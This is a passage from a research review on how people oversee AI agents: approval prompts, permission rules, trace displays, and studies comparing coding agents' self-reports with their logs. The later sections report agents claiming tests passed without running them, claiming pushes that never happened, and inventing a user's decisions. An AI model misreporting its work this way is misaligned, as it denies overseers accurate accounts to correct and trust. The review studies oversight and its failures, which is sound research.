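This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had kept to their early approval rate, they would still have approved 83% of the dangerous commands. That rate means they caught about 17% near the start of a session, less than the 20% that Turan's simulated reviewer catches when most tired. Reducing the number of prompts may therefore help less than the simulation suggests, unless people also treat the remaining prompts differently.

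The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with other people who saw it late. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether the experimenters randomized when the command appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been mainly those who clicked through fastest.

Reviewers may become less careful after far fewer than 50 prompts. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Some tasks contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The groups are small, and the paper treats the difference as suggestive.

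### Testers and people working on their own projects

Anthropic's experiment could exaggerate how careless people are. Its testers would lose nothing if a command wiped a test environment, and some may have thought their job was to finish the coding task quickly. Developers working on their own projects know which files matter, and they know what they asked for, which makes an unrelated command easier to notice.

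Other differences work in the opposite direction. People who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Developers at work have deadlines and other tasks competing for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in these conditions. Developers may also have used the same agent for months without an accident. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, those with manual approval more often contained serious harm that the user had not requested. However, users had chosen their own approval mode, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

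The 13.6% figure may not apply outside the experiment, but the gap between people and the monitor is so large that it would remain even if the figure were off by a good deal. To match the monitor, developers working on their own projects would have to block dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

### Setting rules in advance

If people answer individual prompts badly, they might do better by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet.

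Yan compared three arrangements. With per-action approval, participants answered a prompt for every action. With automated review, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. With user-written rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The software then applied their choices. Five actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

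| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjusting for differences between actions and for the order in which they appeared, Yan found that rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in every group completed nearly all the necessary actions.

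Rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving was about 13 seconds, and the data were compatible with anything from a 46-second saving to a 21-second loss. Writing the rules took roughly half a minute, so the saving could grow if people kept the same rules for weeks. The test lasted only one simulated day, so it could not show whether people would keep their rules that long or how often they would need to change them.

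Most rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under the rules, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically.

"Ask" postpones the decision until the agent is ready to act, and it did little to protect preferences that people had already expressed. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle several example actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an action but had set a rule that led to a prompt for it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

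Broad categories explain some of this reluctance to commit. A rule of "never" for spending would have blocked a necessary airport ride along with the lounge pass. For private information, "never" would not have blocked any necessary action, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Participants did not know what the assistant would do later, so keeping the choice open may have seemed sensible.

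It is harder to explain why people with rules approved more of the overreach they saw. Some of the difference arose because people who had chosen "never" for an action did not see it again, which left a more permissive group to answer the prompts. This cannot explain the whole result, because rules blocked less overreach even when the automatic refusals are included. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment did not test that explanation, though participants in all three groups reported similarly high control.

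Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison with per-action approval. Among people who were randomly assigned, however, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. Overreach was also not always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the per-action group approved it, perhaps because they found it helpful. Excluding that action raises the share of overreach the group blocked from 60% to about 68%.

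### Why people refused more in Yan's study

Yan's participants refused far more of the actions they were supposed to refuse than Anthropic's testers did, even though the testers were professionals.

| | Anthropic | Yan, per-action approval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Professional testers | People from outside the software industry |
| Task | Coding in a test environment | Supervising an assistant through a simulated day |
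| Prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Prompts that deserved refusal | 1 | 7 |
| What the participant read | A command | A plain description with the data, recipient or amount |
| Possible harm | Severe | Often small or debatable |
| Share refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

People refused modest purchases more often than dangerous commands. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish which difference mattered most, but the visibility of the danger is a strong candidate. A person has to stop to read and interpret a destructive command to recognize it, whereas someone who hasn't asked for a $25 lounge pass can see at once that a request to buy one is unnecessary.

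The frequency of bad actions probably mattered too. In Yan's simulated day, more than a third of the prompts concerned overreach, so participants regularly had a reason to refuse. Anthropic's testers might answer dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one, and until then they could safely approve without reading. Ordinary use of coding agents is closer to Anthropic's test. Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, which may have made them unusually alert to permissions.

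The automated reviewers also had different powers. In Yan's study, the model identified every case of overreach but could only pass it to a person, who approved it 46% of the time. Anthropic's monitor could block an action itself, and Anthropic counted blocked actions as stopped. The studies show that a model can pick out most of the actions that need attention, but that much of this benefit is lost when a person makes the final decision. If the model makes the final decision, however, it may refuse actions the user would gladly have approved, such as the call to the airport.

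### Supervising an agent as it works

Some agents operate a web browser while the user watches and can stop them at any time. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of supervision in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with dark patterns. These are manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data or a form that makes an optional account look compulsory.

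Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on eight others. Each task contained one of 16 dark patterns. Participants watched a recording of Operator alongside text describing its actions. They could pause the recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

Supervised runs avoided 10 of the 16 patterns more often than people did alone, and avoided two less often. The other four showed no difference because everyone avoided them. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for the ticked box, but fell from 40% to 25% for the form that seemed to require an account. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, so one or two decisions could change a result considerably.

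Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. In an earlier part of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs avoided those 11 between 91 and 100% of the time, so supervisors had little to correct. The other five are a better test of human judgement. Supervised runs avoided them between 25 and 82% of the time, depending on the pattern, and did better than people working alone on four of the five. This suggests that a pause at the right moment can help, but many people still let the agent continue.

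Participants often avoided a trick by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping protected them even if they did not recognize the trick, but it left the task unfinished, which the avoidance rates do not reflect.

Supervision narrowed what people looked at, an effect Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Several participants examined only the product Operator had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Tunnelling is a particular problem when the agent overlooks a better option, because the supervisor is likely to overlook it too.

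The text beside the browser was a form of inspectable intent, but it made supervision more work. Eight participants described switching between the text and the screen, and they often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. The text described what Operator was doing without explaining why, and 13 participants said they had to guess its reasons. One assumed Operator had chosen a product because it was the cheapest. Adding reasons might remove the guesswork but would also give people more to read while the page was changing. Tang and colleagues suggest putting short explanations and warnings on the page, next to the item they concern.

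People may find it easier to prevent a bad action with a plan than to stop one they are watching. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies with 48 people supervising agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success in intervening to the same extent once such an action became visible.

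This supports a more limited claim for plans than the one usually made for inspectable intent. A plan can reduce the number of errors that reach the reviewer without making the reviewer much better at catching the rest. In Chen and colleagues' study, whether participants intervened depended both on having a way to stop the agent and on recognizing, while it was working, when it needed their judgement.

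## Experiments on checking finished work from a trace

People often give an agent a task and do something else until it finishes. They then have an answer and a trace, and must decide whether to accept the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined this kind of checking in three studies with 12 participants each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

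The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its ordinary trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots of the browser. A patient reviewer could follow a run from beginning to end.

### What people missed in the ordinary trace

The researchers began by watching people run three tasks at once. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect the combined work of the person and the agent.

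| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket | 9 | 1 | The trace reported an item that was not in the basket |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent usually failed to scroll through the appetizer section |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | Most often, the agent guessed a ticket price |

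The aquarium task concerned two adults and two children, aged five and two, who planned to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The saving from buying passes is four times the cost of one visit, minus the cost of the passes. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated the price and carried on. If that estimate is $5 too low, the saving is $20 too low, and nothing about the final figure looks odd. Three of the six people noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer.

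The request also left some choices open. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents can get different prices. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

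The website's layout seems to have determined the agent's assumption about residency. The aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim resident prices, and the agent consistently assumed the family were not residents. The website of a children's museum in the same city listed all the prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed the family were residents.

These results don't measure how often participants detected problems, because some saw a problem that the agent then failed to fix, and others saw one and let it go. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The researchers were also lenient in accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

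In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the basket held three items and believed it, but the basket held two. Displaying the false record more clearly would not have helped. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* investigates the separate question of how often agents' accounts are false.

### Showing the process or the outcome

Participants found the ordinary trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays:

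- **Flowchart** shows the agent's main actions as a series of linked boxes.
- **Citation** gives a written justification of the answer, with phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification** lists the requirements a correct answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made. For the aquarium, "the family does not live in Washington" would be an assumption.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, judged finished tasks with all three displays. With each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one. They could still consult the original trace.

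| Display | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification, which showed the least about the agent's process, but the display may not be the reason. Each display was used with different tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. Participants also spent about a third longer with it and opened the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display. The extra time and the original trace may have done more than the list of requirements to help them catch some of the errors.

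Participants' opinions were similarly split. On average, they ranked the ordinary trace last for overall preference, but those the researchers asked about checking ranked it first for that purpose because of its detail.

### Greater confidence without greater accuracy

The researchers then built a new display that combined the specification with the full trace. It marks each requirement with a green tick if it is met, a yellow question mark if its status is unknown, or a red cross if it is contradicted. Selecting a requirement or assumption takes the reader to the relevant lines of the trace and highlights part of a screenshot.

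Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the old display and four with the new one. The agent's answer was wrong in half the tasks. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use a web browser.

Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display (73%) and 37 of 48 with the new one (77%). The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came from the right answers, of which they rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

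To compare the displays, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used effect sizes. An effect size expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary, which makes it possible to compare seconds with ratings. Their measure is Hedges' *g*:

**g = J × (new average − old average) / s**

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around their average, and *J* corrects for small samples. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 270.8 seconds with the old display and 229.6 with the new one. The difference is −41.2 seconds, *s* is about 61.7 and *J* is about 0.97, so *g* is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

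A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with there being no effect.

| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
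| Time, all judgements | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all judgements (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for the new display's effect on the time taken to catch an error runs from roughly 100 seconds faster to about 8 seconds slower. The display probably helped, but the study does not establish this.

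The increase in confidence when people missed an error is the only result in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The estimate is based on 11 missed errors with each display. The researchers also calculated effects for several subsets of the data, which makes it more likely that at least one interval would exclude zero by chance.

Other figures from the study support this. With the old display, participants who accepted a wrong answer were less confident (3.64) than those who accepted a right one (5.05). With the new display, the two figures were almost the same, at 4.82 and 4.71. If that pattern holds more widely, a team using the old display could ask for a second opinion whenever a reviewer accepted an answer with low confidence, but with the new display this would no longer pick out the mistakes.

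### What 12 participants can support

A sample size of twelve is normal for this kind of research. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, found that twelve was the most common sample size in papers at the 2014 meeting of CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

A group of twelve is good for discovering how people make mistakes. If several experienced users overlook a guessed ticket price, the problem is real, and what they say while working can suggest a cause. But the group is too small to measure a moderate improvement. Participants detected 13 of the 24 wrong answers, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 72%, if the judgements are treated as independent. The new display could have raised or lowered detection by 25 percentage points and still produced these results by chance.

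The study therefore found no evidence that the new display improves accuracy, but it did not show that the display makes no difference. The study setting may have hidden a benefit, because many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which would reduce any difference in accuracy between the two displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### When a sensible method replaces a check

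Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that people rely on the process looking reasonable instead of checking whether the agent carried it out correctly.

This can happen in the aquarium task because looking up the prices, multiplying by four and subtracting is a sound method whether the agent found the youth price or invented it. A flowchart makes the method prominent, but a box labelled "find ticket prices" could hide the guess. In the comparison of the three short displays, participants made this mistake most often with the flowchart, but the ranking is uncertain because the tasks differed.

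Hiding the process instead makes the work harder to follow. One participant said the specification left the context "very torn apart", and others had trouble working out where they were in the citation display. Reviewers who don't know the order of events can't tell which later results depend on an early mistake, so they have to check each claim separately.

The combined display was meant to provide both, and participants cited a reasonable process less often when they accepted wrong answers. They may have relied on the ticks instead. The researchers assigned the ticks according to the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

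Studies of written reasoning offer some support for this explanation. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people began by asking whether the model's plan was reasonable, and many found long reasoning too repetitive and poorly organized to follow. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues asked 800 people each to read one model's reasoning about a moral question and say whether it contained an error. Readers reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% where it included an invented detail, and only 39% where it left out an important step. Some of these correct reports were probably guesses, since 16% of readers also reported errors in sound reasoning.

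Moral questions are unlike most agent tasks, but the difference between the types of error makes sense. A careful reader can find a contradiction in the text, whereas they have to think of a missing step independently to notice it, as a participant would have had to think of resident prices at the aquarium.

### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me*, the study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, shows that programmers can miss an agent's errors even though they can run its work as well as read about it, which should make errors easier to find. Each participant completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic tests, and in the other two it had a visible failure, which made the tests fail and came with a comment identifying the problem.

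Participants could submit their work only after the tests passed, so there is no comparable detection rate for visible failures. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing did not guarantee correct code.

In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test of cancelled charges might not expose it.

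Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for one task to 9 in 12 for the refund task, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

The study separates three meanings of oversight that are easy to confuse:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they can be seen to do, such as reading code, running tests or questioning the agent.
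- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Perceived oversight poorly predicted whether participants resolved a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Behavioural oversight also occurred in nearly every case, as the number of cases reaching each stage shows.

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
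|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. More cases failed at choosing what to check than at any other step. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In five others, they misread the evidence in front of them.

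Ratings of thoroughness were more useful than ratings of confidence, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough out of five on the task where they succeeded. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

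Beginner programmers resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Experience with AI agents had no measurable relationship with success, so knowing how to judge the work seems to matter more than experience delegating it.

Participants also improved during the session. After three tasks they learned which of their solutions had been correct, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They made additional checks about equally often in both halves but targeted them better in the second. Specific feedback may therefore help reviewers more than a general warning to be careful. The study had no group without feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. Participants remained just as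 confident when they were wrong.

### Which displays help with which errors

The overall detection rates from the two sets of studies are not comparable, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge finished answers, while the programmers in the other studies had to complete a task and repair any fault. In both sets, people checked the work but often checked something that could not reveal the error.

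Better displays help when the software has recorded the failure. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which shows a coding agent's run as a diagram with failed actions in red. Twenty people used either VibeTrace or ordinary logs to answer questions about what an agent had done and where errors occurred. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the logs, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

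In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit when eight people looked up facts about long runs. Their display cut the average time per question from 145 seconds to 90 and raised accuracy from 80 to 93%, although one very low score with the comparison display accounts for part of the gain in accuracy. In both experiments the answers were in the record. When an agent estimates a ticket price, however, there is no failed action to mark in red, and a reviewer who finds the estimate must still decide whether it is acceptable.

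To help people catch **a factual claim that does not match its source**, showing the source works better than explaining the claim. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested 162 people on checking details that an AI system had taken from news articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. The published averages imply the detection rates in this table.

| What people could consult | Average time per judgement | Wrong details caught (approximate) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
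|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 4.1 |
| The three most relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 4.2 |
| An AI-written explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 4.2 |

The explanations saved the most time, but people who used them missed far more errors and were just as confident. This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, while participants believed it was checking whether the answer was right. The selected paragraphs were a better compromise, though people with the full article were the most accurate on answers that combined information from several places.

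Explanations do little to help reviewers catch **errors of logic**. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers on assertions, short pieces of code that state what a program's result must satisfy. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, about chance level, and were similarly confident about both. Adding plain-language explanations brought no overall improvement, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation did. When an agent writes and explains its own tests, a reviewer may therefore misjudge the tests as well as the work they check.

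**Hidden assumptions** are the errors that a specification is meant to expose. People praised the lists of assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors, but the combined display did not help them catch more wrong answers. The quality of the lists also depends on who writes them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared theirs by hand, but a working product would need AI to find the important decisions.

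Asking for objections is another way to direct attention to possible errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave groups of 25 people AI answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Half of the answers were wrong. The results imply that people accepted about 54% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 57% when they also saw an argument for it, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against it.

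Palod and colleagues conclude that showing people the model's reasoning also persuades them whether or not the answer is right. Their pooled figures only partly support this. People who saw the reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for people who saw only the answer, but both groups accepted about 53% of the wrong ones. These differences are small for groups of this size, though showing arguments for and against an answer looks more promising than showing only a defence of it.

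A trace could help reviewers find **defects that pass the available tests** by listing what the tests do not cover. *Looks Fine to Me* proposes this but does not evaluate it. In the refund task, a programmer who read "no test includes a refund" would know what to try next, while one who saw a green tick beside "all tests passed" might stop checking.

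## How closely agents' plans and reports match their logs

In the failed pizza order, the participant read the trace correctly, but the trace was wrong. To find out how often traces are wrong in ordinary work, researchers compare agents' plans and self-reports with the log, which the agent does not write.

Much of the evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding sessions from open-source developers who had installed Entire, a tool that saves prompts, responses and tool calls alongside the code. These developers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. Some of the worst sessions are probably missing, because the log may never reach the public project if a developer abandons all of an agent's work.

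The collection also grew from 205 projects in its first release, in April 2026, to 707 in the September release, which had more than three times as many sessions. The share of agents' code that remained in developers' saved changes rose from 44% in the first release to 59% in the September one, so results from the first release may not describe later sessions.

### Comparing three records

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the first release, which contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. For each session they looked for a plan, a log and a self-report. The plan was whatever the agent wrote about its next steps before its last tool call, plus any task-list entries. The self-report was its final message. Only 11.5% of sessions included written reasoning, so most of the plans came from ordinary messages and task lists.

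Comparing prose directly with tool calls makes little sense, so the researchers translated all three records into sequences of six action types and then calculated four measures. The action types were reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, orchestrating (managing task lists or other agents), and anything else.

**Divergence** is the share of the plan that does not appear in the log in the planned order:

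**Divergence = 1 − (longest sequence of steps shared by plan and log / steps in the plan)**

The shared steps must come in the same order, but other steps can come between them. Suppose the plan is read, write, execute and the log is read, execute, write. The longest shared sequence has two steps, such as read and write, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

This test is lenient because an agent that plans to edit one file and edits another still counts as following a plan to "write". The steps of a short plan are also easy to find in the right order somewhere in a long log.

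**Omission** is the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to. If a report refers to 2 of 22 actions, omission is 20/22, or about 0.91.

**Recoverability** measures how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the self-report alone. The researchers gave a language model each report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, without adding others that seemed likely. They scored the list with a standard measure called F1:

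**F1 = 2 × correctly inferred actions / (inferred actions + logged actions)**

If the model infers four actions from a report and all four are among 22 in the log, the score is 8/26, or 0.31.

**Repair** measures how much more closely the self-report matches the plan than the log. It is the share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan, minus the share that appear in order in the log. Suppose the agent in the first example reports read, write, execute, as planned. All three steps match the plan and two match the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = +1/3. A negative value means the report is closer to the log than to the plan.

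Not every session had all three records, so the number of sessions differs between measures.

| Measure | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Recoverability | 5,289 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Repair | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

### How much the reports leave out

On average, a self-report referred to about one action in eleven, and the researchers conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I edited twelve files" counts as a reference to one edit. A report with four claims about 59 actions therefore cannot score below 0.93 on omission. Four correct inferences about the same session would give a recoverability score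 of 0.13.

A reviewer also cannot use a sparse report as a warning sign, because omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.5) in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is too small to be useful, although the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result by describing it as no dependence. Recoverability had almost no correlation with divergence (−0.006).

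Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, but the odds that a developer later changed the agent's code did not vary with divergence from the plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Agents often have good reason to change their plans once they have read the code, so a reviewer who treated every departure as a fault would waste much of their time.

### Reports that drift back towards the plan

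Reports resembled the plan more than the log (positive repair) in only 39% of sessions, but repair rose with divergence. The regression predicts that repair will be 0.77 higher in a session that departs completely from its plan than in one that follows it exactly (95% interval 0.65 to 0.90). The rank correlation between repair and divergence was 0.55. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report reduced the predicted difference to 0.73.

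Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as agents describing improvised work as if it had followed the original plan. If so, reports would be least reliable about the order of events in the sessions where a reviewer most needs to know what changed.

However, part of this relationship follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any steps the report shares with the plan also appear in the log, and repair cannot be positive. The highest value repair can reach rises as divergence grows. Even reports with no connection to their sessions could therefore show some drift. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the effect is real, which the adjustment for length does not.

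The measure also does not test whether the reported outcome is true. An agent could describe its steps in the planned order for readability and still correctly report that the bug is gone.

### Why the comparison gives no rate of false claims

The researchers used a language model to extract plans and to judge claims that simple matching rules could not classify, and they checked both the extractions and the judgments by hand. The extraction was reasonably accurate. In 50 passages, the model listed 171 planned steps, 33 of which were not in the text, and it missed no planned steps in 41 of the passages.

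The check on claims failed. A person compared 99 claims with their logs, without seeing the model's verdicts, and judged whether any action supported each claim.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **Person: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The model credited 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported. The two agreed on 56% of claims, compared with 45% expected by chance. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.185 out of 1.

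The model rated 35.3% of claims across the whole dataset as unsupported, but it was too lenient for this to be a reliable estimate of the true rate. The person's figure of 63 out of 99 doesn't represent claims in general either, because the researchers drew that sample from claims their rules had failed to match and balanced it across the model's verdicts. The model's leniency also makes the omission figure slightly too low, because the model sometimes matched a claim to an action that did not support it.

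One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contains no such command. A reader can check a claim about an action by finding the tool call, but can check a claim about an outcome only if the log also shows a separate action that verified it. About a third of all claims were about outcomes.

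### How often reports contain false or unsupported claims

In a later study, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled one report from each of several hundred SWE-chat sessions. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgements. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained two or more. The researchers did not fault a claim solely because it lacked a test.

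This is the best available figure for these sessions, but Yang and colleagues do not present it as a rate for the whole collection. They took one report per session, however many it contained, and could not resolve some claims because the evidence was missing.

The errors seldom involve invented work. Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version. In both cases, a reviewer looking for evidence would have found real test or health-check results.

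*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared agents' descriptions of their proposed changes with the code itself and found that the two were generally consistent. But a description can match the edits closely and still be wrong about whether they solved the problem.

Most false claims are also not serious. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers at Transluce looked for overselling, where an agent would leave a reasonable user with a materially better picture than the evidence supports. They found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims of any severity in about 20 times that share of reports. The Transluce researchers counted a case as severe if it had major consequences, such as putting untested code into live use, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. They had AI models judge the sessions and designed the process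 to avoid false alarms about severe cases, so the 1.8% figure may be somewhat low.

In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user and record the answers for other agents to follow. Its question tool was broken and returned no answers to its sixteen questions. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them as a record. In a mild case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login it could not pass. It had written and deployed the link, and the user could check it at a glance.

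### What developers notice and correct

Many unfaithful claims matter only if someone relies on them, and the logs show some of the cases where a developer discovered one. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. Two experts reviewed 200 of these episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

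Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes in which developers complained about a problem. The figure is not a share of all sessions or reports. In one example, a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place, but the developer got an error when trying the feature because the database lacked a required column.

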